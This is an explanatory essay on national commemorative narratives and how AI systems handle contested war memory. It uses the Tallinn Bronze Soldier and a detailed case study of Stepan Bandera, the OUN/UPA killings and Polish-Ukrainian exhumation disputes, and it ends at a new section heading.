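# How AI systems should write about war heroes, war crimes and national commemoration

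## What a national commemorative narrative is

A national commemorative narrative is a story about the past that a community repeats in ceremonies, monuments and lessons to say who it is and whom it honours. Many of these stories concern wars, and two nations that lived through the same war often tell opposite ones. People on every side now ask AI language models about these wars and request speeches, lessons and memorial texts.

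One example is a bronze statue of a Red Army soldier with bowed head, which Soviet authorities unveiled in the centre of Tallinn, Estonia's capital, in 1947, on the third anniversary of the army's entry into the city. Many Russians, including many in Estonia's Russian-speaking minority, see the soldier as a symbol of the victory over Nazi Germany and of relatives who died to win it, while many Estonians associate him with the return of a Soviet occupation that began in 1940 and lasted until 1991. When the Estonian government moved the statue to a military cemetery in April 2007, two nights of rioting followed and the Russian government protested angrily. In *Collective memory and narrative templates*, James Wertsch, an American scholar of memory, attributes the strength of the Russian reaction to habits of storytelling that underlie individual accounts of the war.

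### Memory that belongs to a group

The study of such habits usually starts from Maurice Halbwachs (1877–1945), a French sociologist who popularized the term "collective memory". *The Narrative Organization of Collective Memory* (Wertsch, 2008) defines it as a representation of the past shared by members of a group. In the chapter *Historical Memory and Collective Memory*, Halbwachs explains how people come to "remember" what they never saw. He remembers Reims because he lived there for a year, but he knows that Joan of Arc brought Charles VII there for his coronation only because he has heard or read about it. He calls this second kind of memory borrowed. Most citizens remember their nation's wars in this borrowed way, through parents, films, school and the yearly ceremony.

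Since the 1920s, critics have objected that a nation cannot remember because it has no brain. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett accepted that there is memory in a group but denied that there is memory of the group, a distinction that Wertsch adopts. Susan Sontag went further, in a passage quoted in Aleida Assmann's *History and Memory*. She wrote that what people call collective memory is "not a remembering but a stipulating", in which somebody decides that an event matters and how it is said to have happened. Halbwachs would have agreed in part, since he also held that only individuals remember, though they do much of it together, as Olick and Robbins (1998) point out in *Social Memory Studies*. Sontag's wording raises the practical question of who does the stipulating.

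In *The Memory Debate*, the opening chapter of his book *Remaking America*, the American historian John Bodnar distinguishes official memory from vernacular memory. Official memory comes from leaders, in small towns as well as in governments and armies, who want unity and loyalty to existing institutions. They describe the past in ideal and timeless terms. Vernacular memory comes from people with first-hand experience in smaller communities, and it conveys what events felt like. His example is the Vietnam Veterans Memorial in Washington. Veterans and those who cared about them wanted a place to grieve for their dead, while national politicians and many other veterans wanted a monument to patriotism and valour. The same person can hold both kinds of memory. A father may say that his son died defending the country and also feel that the death was needless. Bodnar thinks official memory usually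 prevails, though often by taking over a figure whom ordinary people already honour. For example, communities in the American Midwest commemorated pioneers as the ancestors who had founded their families and towns, and officials later recast them as builders of the nation.

Memory of either kind needs something to attach to. The French historian Pierre Nora (1989), in *Between Memory and History*, calls these things *lieux de mémoire*, sites of memory, though many of his examples are not places. A site of memory is material, functional and symbolic. An archive qualifies only if people's imagination gives it a symbolic aura, and a school textbook or a veterans' reunion only if it is also the object of a ritual; a minute's silence is almost purely symbolic. There must also be a will to remember, since otherwise anything old would count. Nora believed that modern societies build such sites because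 the living memory of villages and churches has gone. Bodnar, in *Pierre Nora, National Memory, and Democracy*, thinks this contrast exaggerates how coherent earlier times were. Nora also thought that one could justify moving a monument to the dead without changing its meaning. The events in Tallinn count against this view. Estonian officials could say that a cemetery is a fitting place for a soldier's monument, but many Russians took its removal from the centre as a judgement on the soldier.

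### Where the story begins and ends

Yael Zerubavel's *Recovered Roots* (1995) studies how Zionist settlers and then Israelis remade the Jewish past. In her terms, each act of commemoration turns a segment of the past into a commemorative narrative, a story with a moral for the people who gather to hear it. A master commemorative narrative lies behind the separate stories. It is the broad storyline that gives members of the group their general idea of where they come from, including its great ages, declines and turning points. The Zionist one ran from national life in antiquity through a long exile to revival in the ancient land. *The "Mythological Sabra" and Jewish Past* describes it as a sweeping interpretation that led from antiquity towards a goal in the present.

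Zerubavel follows three episodes that Zionists fitted into this storyline: the defence of the fortress of Masada against the Romans in 73 CE, the Bar Kokhba revolt some sixty years later, and the defence of Tel Hai, a small Jewish settlement in Galilee, in 1920. All three ended in death and defeat, and she shows how they became heroic myths in Israeli memory.

The meaning of a commemorative narrative depends largely on where it starts and stops. At Tel Hai, several defenders died and the survivors abandoned the settlement that night. If the story ends there, it is about a loss. But settlers came back within the year, and the area later became part of Israel. Including those events makes it a story of sacrifice that secured the land, although the facts about the fighting are the same. At Masada, the starting point matters just as much. The people in the fortress killed themselves rather than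 become slaves, and a version that opens with the Roman siege presents them as a small band choosing freedom. Josephus, the ancient historian whose account is the basis for the story, also reports that the same group had earlier raided the Jewish village of En Gedi and killed more than 700 people. A version that opens with that raid introduces the defenders as killers of other Jews.

None of this requires a ministry to direct it. Zerubavel describes the new tradition as a joint creation of politicians, writers and educators, which rival groups later answered with counter-memories. Her account of the later disputes over Masada includes sections headed "Suicide or Martyrdom?" and "Heroism or Escapism?". In both disputes, the two sides agree on what happened but disagree about what to call it.

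The Tallinn dispute also depends on when the story starts. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed the Molotov–Ribbentrop Pact, whose secret protocol put Estonia in the Soviet sphere. Soviet troops occupied the country in June 1940, and Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Russians commonly start the story of what they call the Great Patriotic War on that date, so in their account the soldiers who reached Tallinn in 1944 were driving out an invader. Estonians who start in 1939 or 1940 see the same soldiers as an occupying army returning. Russia and Ukraine dispute a much older beginning. Klimenko (2026), in *Kievan Rus Is Ours!*, argues that the collapse of the Soviet Union broke Russia's national memory, and that the ruling elite tried to repair it with a story of unbroken Russian statehood reaching back to Kievan Rus, the medieval realm centred on Kyiv. Ukrainians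 begin their own national story with the same realm.

### Plots that outlast their characters

Wertsch adds a layer beneath the individual stories. A specific narrative has dates, places and named actors. A schematic narrative template is the general plot that many specific narratives in one tradition have in common, and people use it without noticing. His main example is the Russian template that Wertsch calls the expulsion of foreign enemies:

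1. Russia lives in peace and does not interfere with others.
2. A foreign enemy attacks it viciously and without provocation.
3. Russia nearly loses everything.
4. Through heroism, alone and against all odds, it triumphs and drives the enemy out.

The plot fits the Mongols in the thirteenth century, the Swedes in the eighteenth, Napoleon in the nineteenth and Hitler in the twentieth. It also survives changes of regime. The post-Soviet account of the war looked like a radical rewriting of the Soviet one, but according to Oxford University Press (2021) it told the same basic story with different characters.

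Wertsch's evidence is a set of short essays on the course of the Second World War. He collected them around 2000 from 38 Russian adults who had gone to school in Soviet times and 139 younger people who had finished school afterwards, and he prints three. A man of 55 from Novosibirsk goes through the expected battles in order and writes that the countries of Eastern Europe welcomed the Red Army as liberators. He leaves out the secret protocol and Stalin, whom the textbooks of his school years had also dropped. A Moscow boy of 15 names no battles. He writes that the war was unexpected, terrible and bloody, and that Hitler was a second Napoleon. Wertsch takes the comparison as a sign that the boy had kept the plot but lost nearly all the facts.

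This evidence is suggestive but not proof. Three essays out of 177 illustrate a pattern without measuring it, and a plot this general fits many stories. Wertsch concedes that it would fit Pearl Harbor if "American" replaced "Russian", and he bases his claim that Russians use it more widely than others on his own experience. He also notes that Russia has suffered repeated invasions, so the template has a basis in history. The template does offer one reason why new information does so little to settle the quarrel over the statue. To people who understand history through this plot, an Estonian who calls the Red Army an occupier casts Russia as the foreign enemy, and an archive document about 1940 will not easily make that less insulting.

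### History and commemoration

In *Historical Memory and Collective Memory*, Halbwachs argued that each group has its own collective memory but that there is only one history, because historians step outside every group and give each fact the same standing. Groups want to recognise themselves in their past, so they notice what has stayed the same, while historians look for what changed. Nora drew a sharper contrast, arguing that memory makes the past sacred and history removes that sacredness.

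Commemoration also serves purposes that a scholarly article does not. People at a war memorial honour the dead and renew their ties with one another. The historian Yosef Yerushalmi, whom Olick and Robbins quote, complained that collective memory is drastically selective, but insisted that historical writing about the Jews could never replace Jewish memory.

Many scholars reject the line between history and memory as Halbwachs drew it. Historians also select and shape the past when they decide which sources count, where a chapter opens and who its main characters are. Olick and Robbins set out this objection, drawing on Peter Novick and Hayden White, among others. Novick showed how closely American historical scholarship followed the politics of its day, and White questioned whether knowledge of the past can be separated from interpretation. In the most radical version of the objection, historians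 rank above other people who remember the past only because their profession has the power to say so. Nora's own work offers good evidence for the objection. The founders of France's leading historical journal promised in 1876 to work methodically "for the greatness of the fatherland", and he calls the French historian of that period half preacher, half soldier. Historians also use memory as material. An essay in The New York Review of Books points to Henry Rousso, who wrote a history of postwar France through its changing memory of the wartime Vichy regime.

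The objection defeats the idea that a historian can write from no point of view, but it does much less harm to the more modest claim that historians have to answer to evidence. For example, the Soviet government denied until 1989 that the secret protocol existed, and speakers at victory parades had no need to mention it. A historian of 1939 who left it out would have had to answer colleagues who had the text. Wreath-laying ceremonies have no such procedure for challenging omissions, and people don't attend them for one. Even so, every sentence of a commemorative speech can be accurate, including when the speech owes its force to where it begins the story. The sociologist Barry Schwartz, again in Olick and Robbins, warned that opposing history and memory too sharply had led his field to treat whatever was not history as invention, and so into "a kind of cynical muckraking".

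### How a language model produces an answer

Wertsch counts calendars, the Internet and stories among the tools groups use to remember. A language model is a newer tool of this kind, and commemorative narratives get into its answers through the way companies make it.

A company first collects an enormous amount of text, including web pages, books, articles and computer code. A training program then has the model predict each next word, or piece of a word, in that text and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. After training, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including a Russian Victory Day address, an Estonian school lesson or a historian's footnote. Companies filter the text for quality, but training rewards the model for predicting the next word, whether the text is an archival study or a parade speech. The amount of text also matters,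 and there is far more in Russian than in Estonian.

The company then tunes the model. Staff, contractors and other AI systems write sample answers or judge which of two answers is better, often by written guidelines, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This stage introduces ideas about balance, tone and caution. When someone uses the system, the model bases its answer on the text it is given. That text normally includes standing instructions from the company or from the business offering the service, which the user seldom sees, and then the prompt, which is the text the user gives the model. The language of the prompt is also part of what the model works from. In many services, software also searches the web and adds passages from the pages it finds, so the answer depends partly on what a search in that language turns up. The model writes its reply piece by piece,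 with some chance in the choice of words, so the same question can bring differently worded answers on different days. Tests have also found that the content of answers can change with the language of the question.

The historian Ernest Lavisse is a useful comparison. Nora recalls that his schoolbook, the *Petit Lavisse*, trained the memory of millions of French children. Lavisse wrote in one language for one nation, his own, and could write "our ancestors" and mean it. He published under his own name, so a German reader who disliked his account of the war of 1870 could buy the book and answer it. Anyone can still compare French and German textbooks from those years.

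A language model serves both communities at once and has no ancestors in either. If it writes "our fallen soldiers" in its own voice to an Estonian and then to a Russian, it implies that it belongs to both nations. Each reader gets a private answer in their own language and doesn't see what the other was told. If the system calls the events of September 1944 a liberation in Russian and an occupation in Estonian, no rival historian will find the contradiction, as one might in published books. In Tallinn, the two readers may be pupils in the same class, with homework on the same statue.

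## Separating fact, interpretation, judgement and honour: the case of Stepan Bandera

Stepan Bandera (1909–1959) led the radical wing of the Ukrainian nationalist movement. Many Ukrainians honour him as a fighter for independence, many Poles and Jews connect his name with mass murder, and Russian officials use it to brand Ukrainians as Nazis. In March 2014, Vladimir Putin called Ukraine's new leaders the ideological heirs of Bandera, "Hitler's accomplice during World War II". Putin used the word "accomplice" to say that Bandera had helped Hitler, to blame him for it, and to imply that no decent country would put up a statue of him. A listener who wants to object has to work out which of these to deny.

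### Four kinds of claim

A contested figure is someone whom one community honours and another condemns for the same period of history. Writing about such a person mixes claims of fact, interpretation, judgement and honour, and being honest requires something different for each.

Claims of fact concern what happened, such as the day German police arrested Bandera or the number of people a unit killed. Evidence can settle them or at least narrow them down. An honest writer states them as precisely as the evidence allows and no more, which often means giving a range. An honest writer also avoids misleading omissions. "The Nazis imprisoned Bandera" is true, but a reader who learns nothing else will suppose that he had opposed Germany all along.

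Interpretive claims are about what caused an event and who was responsible for it. Evidence can support or weaken them, but it doesn't always settle them, because two people can accept every document and still disagree about what makes a leader responsible. A writer who makes such a claim should give the reasons for it, and should include the competing interpretation if serious historians hold it.

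Whether an act was right is a matter of judgement, and the main requirement is consistency. Writers can check theirs by asking whether they would apply the same standard if the two communities changed places. They can also call an act wrong and still be honest. Killing village children because they were Polish was wrong, and moral traditions that agree on little else agree on that. A writer who presents it as one perspective among several exaggerates how much people disagree.

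Finally, claims about honour concern whether a town should name a street after the person, or a state give him a medal. Facts, interpretations and moral judgements don't settle these questions. Someone may think that Bandera's organisation committed terrible crimes and still want to commemorate its resistance to Stalin, or may admire his courage but oppose a statue because of what it would mean to Polish neighbours. The decision belongs to the people who live with the statue. An outside writer can report who honours him, since when and for what stated reason, and can supply the facts that a ceremony leaves out.

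### Bandera and his organisation up to 1941

Bandera was the son of a Greek Catholic priest in Galicia, a region that passed from Austria-Hungary to Poland after the First World War. In *Bandera. An Invitation to a Calmer Conversation*, the Ukrainian historian Andrii Portnov (2021) describes what young nationalists there were reacting to. Two Ukrainian republics had lost their wars for independence. The five million Ukrainians in interwar Poland faced limits on schooling in their own language, and the government never opened the Ukrainian university it had promised in Lviv. Portnov thinks it is too simple to blame Polish policy alone for the radicalism that followed, or to suppose that most Ukrainians shared it.

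The Organization of Ukrainian Nationalists (OUN), founded in Vienna in 1929, wanted an uprising against the Polish state and used assassination to prepare for it. According to Portnov, Bandera planned the killings of a secretary at the Soviet consulate in Lviv in October 1933, the Polish interior minister Bronisław Pieracki in June 1934, and Ivan Babii, the Ukrainian director of a Lviv school, that July. Babii had favoured peaceful coexistence with Poles. Historians calculate that most of the OUN's victims in those years were moderate Ukrainians like him, which doesn't fit the heroic or the hostile version of the story very well. Polish police arrested Bandera in the summer of 1934. A Warsaw court sentenced him to death, but the sentence was later commuted to life imprisonment.

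Bandera got out of prison in September 1939, when Germany and the Soviet Union destroyed the Polish state. The OUN split in 1940, and most of its younger members followed him. In *Stepan Bandera*, the German historian Kai Struve (2022) traces the OUN's dealings with Germany after the split. The OUN hoped that a German war against the Soviet Union would produce a Ukrainian state. German military intelligence started working with Bandera's group in the spring of 1941 because only that group had a strong underground in Soviet-held territory and could prepare a revolt behind the front.

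On 30 June 1941, the day German troops occupied Lviv, Bandera's deputy Yaroslav Stetsko proclaimed a Ukrainian state there. He pledged that it would cooperate with Germany, but nobody in Berlin had agreed to a Ukrainian state, and the Germans demanded that he and Bandera withdraw the proclamation. They refused. The Germans arrested Bandera on 5 July and Stetsko on 9 July, took them to Berlin, and later held them in a special section of the Sachsenhausen concentration camp until the autumn of 1944. Both men kept trying to change German policy for some weeks after their arrest, although Hitler had decided by 16 July against a Ukrainian state. In the autumn of 1941 the Germans arrested many more members of Bandera's group and shot others.

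Even then the OUN regarded the Soviet Union as the greater danger. It began armed resistance to the Germans only in early 1943, through the Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA), which it had created in late 1942 in Volhynia, north of Galicia. A writer can therefore call Bandera either a German ally or a German prisoner, depending on whether the account stops at the end of June 1941 or starts a week later.

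### The killings and who was responsible for them

The OUN committed mass murder in two main waves. In the summer of 1941 its fighters and the local militias it had set up killed several thousand people in western Ukraine whom they took for supporters of Soviet rule, most of them Jews. According to Struve, many in the OUN believed that Jews were the mainstay of the Soviet regime. Some of the violence took the form of pogroms that other residents joined, especially in towns where the Soviet police had just massacred their prisoners.

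In the second, larger wave, UPA units killed Polish villagers in Volhynia and then in Eastern Galicia in 1943 and 1944. Struve gives a minimum of 60,000 dead and notes some estimates of up to 100,000. AFP's *Warsaw and Kyiv exhume Volyn victims at centre of diplomatic quarrel* (2026) cites Polish estimates of 70,000 to 100,000 for 1943 to 1945. Estimates for Volhynia alone are lower, from about 35,000 to 60,000. A writer can resolve part of the disagreement by stating which years and regions each number covers. The UPA also killed Jews who had survived in hiding until then. Struve connects this partly with the many local policemen who had taken part in the German murder of Volhynia's Jews and then deserted to the UPA in the spring of 1943.

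Struve assigns Bandera a share of the responsibility for the murders of 1941. Bandera led the organisation, and the murders resulted largely from its instructions for seizing local power, though the instructions contained no specific order to murder Jews en masse. Stetsko also wrote to him that summer that they were setting up a militia to help "remove the Jews".

The answer is harder for 1943, when Bandera had been in German custody for more than a year and a half. Struve concludes that he no longer had any direct influence on events. The historian Grzegorz Rossoliński-Liebe, who wrote a highly critical biography of Bandera, told the German broadcaster DW that Bandera had no personal part in the murders, and that he had found no evidence of Bandera supporting or condemning ethnic cleansing. Bandera's wife did visit him and help him keep in touch with his followers, but the historian Yaroslav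 Hrytsak thinks Bandera did not fully know what was happening in Ukraine and was at odds with Mykola Lebed, one of the chief architects of the massacres.

Portnov accepts that Bandera was absent but holds that this does not "absolve him", because he led a political organisation whose members committed the crimes. Struve instead emphasises Bandera's role before the war, when he and his followers made the OUN's nationalism more radical. They wanted a state as ethnically uniform as possible, in which "hostile nationalities" such as Poles and Jews would not have equal rights.

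The two historians largely agree on the facts but use the word "responsible" differently. It can mean that a man ordered the killings, that he helped create the conditions for them, or that he is answerable for what his organisation did, whatever he knew. There is strong evidence that Bandera did not give the order in 1943, and fairly good evidence that he helped create the conditions. Whether he is answerable for his organisation depends on a principle about leadership, which archival evidence cannot settle. Without further explanation, it is therefore unfair to write either that Bandera was responsible for the Volhynia massacres or that he had nothing to do with them.

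A similar dispute concerns the police. Rossoliński-Liebe told DW that the OUN joined the Ukrainian police in 1941 and helped the Germans murder Jews. Struve agrees that OUN members served in police units that took part in the Holocaust, that the organisation wanted to keep them there for influence, and that it did not try to stop them. But he says the units' crimes cannot be attributed to the OUN, because the Germans ran the units.

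### Assassination, award and annulment

Bandera spent the rest of his life in West Germany, while the UPA fought the returning Soviet forces until the early 1950s. Portnov quotes figures read out to the Soviet leadership in 1953, according to which the authorities in western Ukraine arrested more than 134,000 people, killed more than 153,000 and deported more than 203,000 for life between 1944 and 1952. Many families there remember the UPA mainly through these years. Bandera took no personal part in this war either. Lev Rebet, a rival in the movement, wrote that Bandera's name had become attached to the organisation far more closely than his work for it justified.

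On 15 October 1959 a KGB agent, Bohdan Stashynsky, killed Bandera in Munich with a pistol that sprayed poison. Many people assumed suicide until Stashynsky fled to West Berlin in 1961 and confessed. The court in Karlsruhe sentenced him to only eight years because it considered the Soviet government the real criminal. Portnov quotes Serhii Plokhy, who wrote a history of the case and thinks the KGB turned a leader who was no longer popular or dangerous into a martyr.

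In January 2010 President Viktor Yushchenko, who had just received 5.45% of the vote in the first round of the presidential election, made Bandera a Hero of Ukraine. He cited "heroism and sacrifice shown in the struggle for the independent Ukrainian state". That February the European Parliament said it hoped Ukraine would reconsider. In April a court in Donetsk ruled the decree unlawful because only a Ukrainian citizen could hold the title and Bandera had never been one. A higher court rejected an appeal in January 2011, and the office of the new president, Viktor Yanukovych, announced that the award was void.

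The court annulled Bandera's award because he had not been a Ukrainian citizen, and it did not rule on his conduct. Many short accounts mention the annulment as if Ukraine had changed its mind about honouring him. The case was political on both sides, but the legal ground is a plain fact, and a writer who omits it encourages readers to mistake a technical ruling for a moral judgement.

### Ukrainian, Polish, Jewish and Russian memories

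Public commemoration of Bandera began in western Ukraine in the early 1990s, and by 2021 there were about forty monuments to him. Portnov writes that people there were mainly commemorating the underground's struggle against the Soviets and the repression that followed. They played down or left out the terrorism of the 1930s, the dealings with Germany and the murder of Poles. Commemoration spread after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and Kyiv renamed its Moscow Avenue after Bandera in 2016. Portnov thinks Bandera has become a symbol of opposition to Putin for many people, even though parties that openly follow the OUN win few votes.

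In *The myth of Stepan Bandera*, Sawicz writes that Bandera is not popular among Ukrainians nowadays but that politicians make use of him. A claim like this needs a date. In a May 2021 poll, 32% of Ukrainians thought his activity had been good for the country and the same share thought it had been bad. In the west, 70% were positive, while negative views prevailed in the south and east. In an April 2022 poll, two months after the full-scale Russian invasion began, 74% viewed him favourably. In another poll that August, nearly half rated his historical role positively. Struve argued in June 2022 that, since 2014, Russian propaganda had largely discredited the charge of "Ukrainian fascism" inside Ukraine, making more room for careful discussion without strengthening the cult of Bandera. The 2022 polls, however, suggest that admiration for him did grow after the full-scale invasion began.

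The central fact for Poles is Volhynia, and many see a monument to Bandera or the UPA as a monument to the people who killed their relatives. Portnov points out that Ukrainians have argued about Bandera almost entirely with Moscow in mind, and have practically ignored Polish memory. Struve adds that Ukrainians often did not believe even well-documented accounts of OUN crimes, because Moscow had used the charge of "Ukrainian fascism" for decades to deny Ukraine its independence.

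Jewish memory centres on the pogroms of 1941 and on the policemen who helped the Germans. Israel and Jewish organisations abroad have protested against official honours. Jews in Ukraine have held different views. During the Maidan protests of 2013–14, some called themselves "Yid-Banderites" to mock the Russian claim that the protesters were fascists. Jewish community leaders in Dnipro opposed naming a street after Bandera but dropped their objection after the full-scale invasion.

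The Russian picture of Bandera comes from Soviet propaganda. Struve writes that it treated all anti-Soviet Ukrainians as German hirelings and concealed Bandera's break with Berlin. "Banderite" became a word for any Ukrainian nationalist, and sometimes for anyone who spoke Ukrainian. After the 2022 invasion, reporters described how Russian soldiers rounded up villagers, calling them "Nazis" or "Banderites".

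### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Ukraine banned Polish searches for the dead in 2017, after Poles dismantled a UPA monument in the village of Hruszowice, and agreed to lift the ban in November 2024. In spring 2025 a joint team recovered the remains of at least 42 people at Puzhnyky, a destroyed village in the Ternopil region. Families and officials buried them there that September.

Relations then worsened over an honour for the UPA. In May 2026, according to Kapitál's *Old grudges in a new war* (2026), Ukrainian soldiers asked to name their unit after the "heroes of the UPA", and President Volodymyr Zelensky approved. Kyiv insisted that the name was not directed against Warsaw. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, responded by withdrawing Zelensky's Order of the White Eagle, the country's highest decoration. Kapitál reports that Russian and Belarusian propaganda had been spreading proposals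 to withdraw it since the second half of May. The two presidents met in July at the NATO summit in Ankara, where Nawrocki warned that UPA symbols could endanger Ukraine's European future, according to Teraz.sk's *Nawrocki* (2026). Calling the unit "the Bandera unit" simplifies the story but makes it less accurate, because the name honours the UPA, not Bandera personally.

Digging continued during the quarrel, and in July 2026 Polish and Ukrainian archaeologists were working at the sites of two vanished villages, Ostrivky and Wola Ostrowiecka. An anthropologist there told AFP that most of the bodies had been dumped into a pit. The deputy head of Poland's Institute of National Remembrance said children made up 30 to 40 percent of the dead. The Ukrainian journalist Kateryna Trokhymchuk reported in *Zhertvy zlochynu* that 55 people were buried just before the 83rd anniversary of the killings.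 Zelensky has promised to open classified intelligence documents.

It is unlikely that all the dead will be found. Leon Popek, a historian at the same institute, says in dzieje.pl's *w obecnej sytuacji ekshumacje na Wołyniu to kwestia kilkuset lat* that Poland can manage two or three exhumations a year under present rules, so Volhynia alone would take several hundred years. Dzieje.pl's *Polskie instytucje chcą kolejnych ekshumacji na Wołyniu* explains that permits, burial places, money and the ownership of objects found with the dead are all unsettled. According to Zoria's *Poland pushed Ukraine to let it dig up Polish WWII dead* (2026), the year's third search at Puzhnyky ended in November with traces of a chapel but no grave, and the team plans to try again next year.

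Ukrainians are looking for their dead in Poland too. In October 2026 they found the remains of more than 40 Ukrainians whom Polish units had killed at Łasków in 1944. *Progress on a sore point for Ukraine and Poland* (Stanovych, 2026) calls it the first find in years from Ukraine's searches in Poland.

### Ten claims about Bandera, sorted

The table lists ten claims people have made about Bandera and his movement, and gives a wording for each that a reader on any side could check.

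| Claim | Kind | Fair wording |
|---|---|---|
| The UPA killed 70,000 to 100,000 civilians, by Polish estimates (AFP) | Fact | UPA units killed tens of thousands of Polish civilians. Estimates for all regions mostly run from 60,000 to 100,000. |
| Bandera is not popular among Ukrainians nowadays (Sawicz) | Fact, about opinion | In May 2021 Ukrainians were evenly divided about him. His standing rose sharply after the invasion of 2022. |
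| The award was unlawful because Bandera was not a citizen (Donetsk court, 2010) | Fact, about law | A court cancelled the title on grounds of citizenship. It did not rule on what he had done. |
| Bandera was "Hitler's accomplice" (Putin, 2014) | Fact, interpretation and judgement together | Bandera's group worked with German military intelligence in 1941 and supported the invasion of the Soviet Union. Germany arrested him that July because he would not withdraw the proclamation of a Ukrainian state. |
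| The OUN joined the police and helped the Germans murder Jews (Rossoliński-Liebe, to DW) | Fact and interpretation | OUN members served in police units that took part in the Holocaust. Historians disagree about whether the organisation is responsible for what those units did. |
| Bandera wanted a fascist state (Rossoliński-Liebe, to DW) | Interpretation | Bandera wanted an ethnically uniform Ukrainian state. Historians disagree about whether to call his movement fascist, partly because they define the word differently. |
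| Detention does not absolve Bandera of his members' crimes (Portnov) | Interpretation resting on a judgement | Bandera was in German custody in 1943, and historians have found no evidence that he directed the killings. Portnov holds him responsible as the organisation's leader. |
| OUN members "executed" Ivan Babii (the OUN, 1934) | Judgement presented as fact | OUN members killed Babii, a Ukrainian school director who favoured coexistence with Poles. The OUN accused him of collaborating with the Polish police. |
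| Bandera showed heroism in the struggle for independence (Yushchenko, 2010) | Judgement and honour | President Yushchenko named Bandera a Hero of Ukraine in 2010 for his part in the struggle for independence. |
| Bandera is not a suitable model for a democratic state (Struve) | Honour | Struve, who also rejects the Russian picture of Bandera, argues that he is no model for a democracy. Many Ukrainians honour him as a symbol of resistance to Moscow. |

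Half of these claims combine more than one kind, and the fair wording is usually longer than the original, which is a problem in a caption or headline. The best way to shorten it is usually to keep the fact and drop the judgement. "Ukrainian nationalist leader, killed by the KGB in 1959" fits under a photograph, although a caption about Volhynia would need a different fact.

### Evaluative labels and attribution

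An evaluative label is a word, such as "hero", "martyr", "traitor" or "terrorist", that both describes and judges. Writers can replace the label with a description, attribute it to the people who use it, or apply it themselves.

Replacing a label with a description works best when the description tells the reader more. "Terrorist" covers everything from threats to mass murder, whereas "planned the assassination of the interior minister" is exact, and a Ukrainian nationalist could not deny it. "Collaborator" needs dates and an account of what the person did. "Banderite" almost always needs replacing because, as Portnov insists, the name can never be neutral. A historian can instead write "members of Bandera's wing of the OUN in 1943", if that is who they mean.

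Attribution means saying who holds a view instead of stating it in one's own voice. It is suitable when the label itself is disputed. Poland calls the Volhynia killings genocide and Ukraine calls them a wartime tragedy, and a reader needs to know both terms to follow the disagreement. Vague attribution doesn't help much, because a reader of "Some consider him a hero" can't tell whether "some" means a fringe group or most of a country. Citing a dated poll or a named decree makes this clear.

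Attribution in the wrong place can also make an established fact look doubtful. AFP rightly attributes its figure of 70,000 to 100,000 deaths to Polish estimates, because other historians give different figures. A careless summary might turn this into "Poland says that the UPA killed civilians", which makes the killings themselves sound like a Polish opinion. Uncertainty about the number of dead is no reason to hedge about whether there was a crime.

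Some labels belong in the writer's own voice. When armed men kill unarmed villagers and dump them in a pit, "massacre" is the accurate word. A milder phrase such as "the Volhynia events" is sanitisation, because it mentions the subject but leaves out the worst facts. "Tragedy" has a similar fault, because a tragedy can happen without a perpetrator. If Polish units killed villagers at Łasków in the same way, then under the symmetry test that was a massacre too. Using the same word for both does not mean the death tolls were equal, and implying that they were would be false balance.

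Disputed technical terms are harder. Struve reports that the OUN does not fit older definitions of fascism, which look at how a party is organised and what it does in practice, but can be made to fit newer ones, which follow the historian Roger Griffin and put ideology first. An article with room to explain this can use the word "fascist", but a two-sentence answer should say "radical nationalist", which historians on both sides of the argument would accept. "Nazi" is wrong as a description of Bandera's movement, which wanted a state of its own that Hitler refused to allow, and a writer should quote the word only as an accusation.

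### The objection that facts and values cannot be separated

The American theorist Hayden White argued, most fully in *Metahistory* (1973), that the plot of a history comes from the historian rather than from the events. A historian can arrange the same events as a romance, a tragedy, a comedy or a satire, and much of the meaning comes from that choice. *De-Mythologizing Bandera*, a collection of review essays, opens by comparing the titles of three Bandera biographies: Petro Mirchuk presents a symbol of revolutionary determination, Mykola Posivnych a life dedicated to freedom, and Rossoliński-Liebe a story of "Fascism, Genocide, and Cult". Even a writer who kept only claims of fact could produce any of these three lives by choosing which facts to include.

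This objection is serious, and it shows that sorting sentences is not enough to make a text neutral. Even so, the facts rule out some plots. Bandera was in custody during the killings in Volhynia, which contradicts a story in which he directs them. A story in which he opposed the Nazis from the beginning conflicts with the events of the spring of 1941. White himself later accepted, in an essay on the Holocaust, that facts would justify dismissing a comic or pastoral story of the Third Reich if it were offered as a literal account. The objection does require the writer to check the whole text as well, by asking where the story starts and stops, and which missing fact an informed reader on each side would notice first.

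In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that words such as "cruel" cannot be split into a neutral description and a separate value. A historian who writes that a ruler was exceptionally cruel, or that the cruelties of a regime provoked rebellions, is both describing and condemning. Putnam argued that people who did not share the moral point of the word would not know how to apply it to new cases. "Massacre" and "murder" work in the same way. Removing every such word from an account of Ostrivky would make it less accurate as well as colder.

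However, Putnam objected only to treating the distinction as a dichotomy, and he said plainly that he had nothing against the distinction itself. A distinction can hold even if some cases are borderline. The four kinds of claim are useful because people settle disagreements about them in different ways. A document can establish the date of Bandera's arrest, but it can't settle whether the people of Lviv should keep his statue, though documents should affect what they think. Writers need to separate description from judgement in words such as "accomplice" or "hero", because readers may accept one and reject the other, but not in a word such as "massacre", where hardly anybody disputes the judgement. "Responsible" is awkward under any scheme, as the difference between Struve and Portnov shows, and the best a writer can do is say which sense they mean.

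A language model that someone asks whether Bandera was a hero could answer along these lines:

> Bandera led a radical nationalist organisation that wanted an independent Ukraine and assassinated Polish officials and Ukrainian opponents. It supported the German invasion in 1941, and its militias killed several thousand people that summer, most of them Jews. Germany arrested him in July 1941 for refusing to give up a Ukrainian state and held him until 1944. While he was held, the insurgent army his organisation had created killed at least 60,000 Poles. Historians have found no evidence that he directed those killings, but disagree about his responsibility as leader. A Soviet agent killed him in 1959. Many Ukrainians honour him as a symbol of resistance to Moscow, while many Poles and Jews see honouring him as honouring a movement that murdered their families.

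An informed Ukrainian would notice that the answer leaves out Polish discrimination against Ukrainians before the war and the Soviet killings and deportations after it, without which the devotion to Bandera is hard to understand. A Pole might object that it omits his aim of a state in which Poles would not have equal rights. Both objections are reasonable, and a longer answer should address them, though it will still not please everyone. openDemocracy's *Bandera mythologies and their traps for Ukraine* warns that anyone who puts Bandera in context, instead of making sharp moral claims, will face accusations from both sides. Complaints from both sides do not prove that an answer is fair, since a careless answer would draw them too, so each one has to be checked against the evidence.

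## How courts and truth commissions establish what happened

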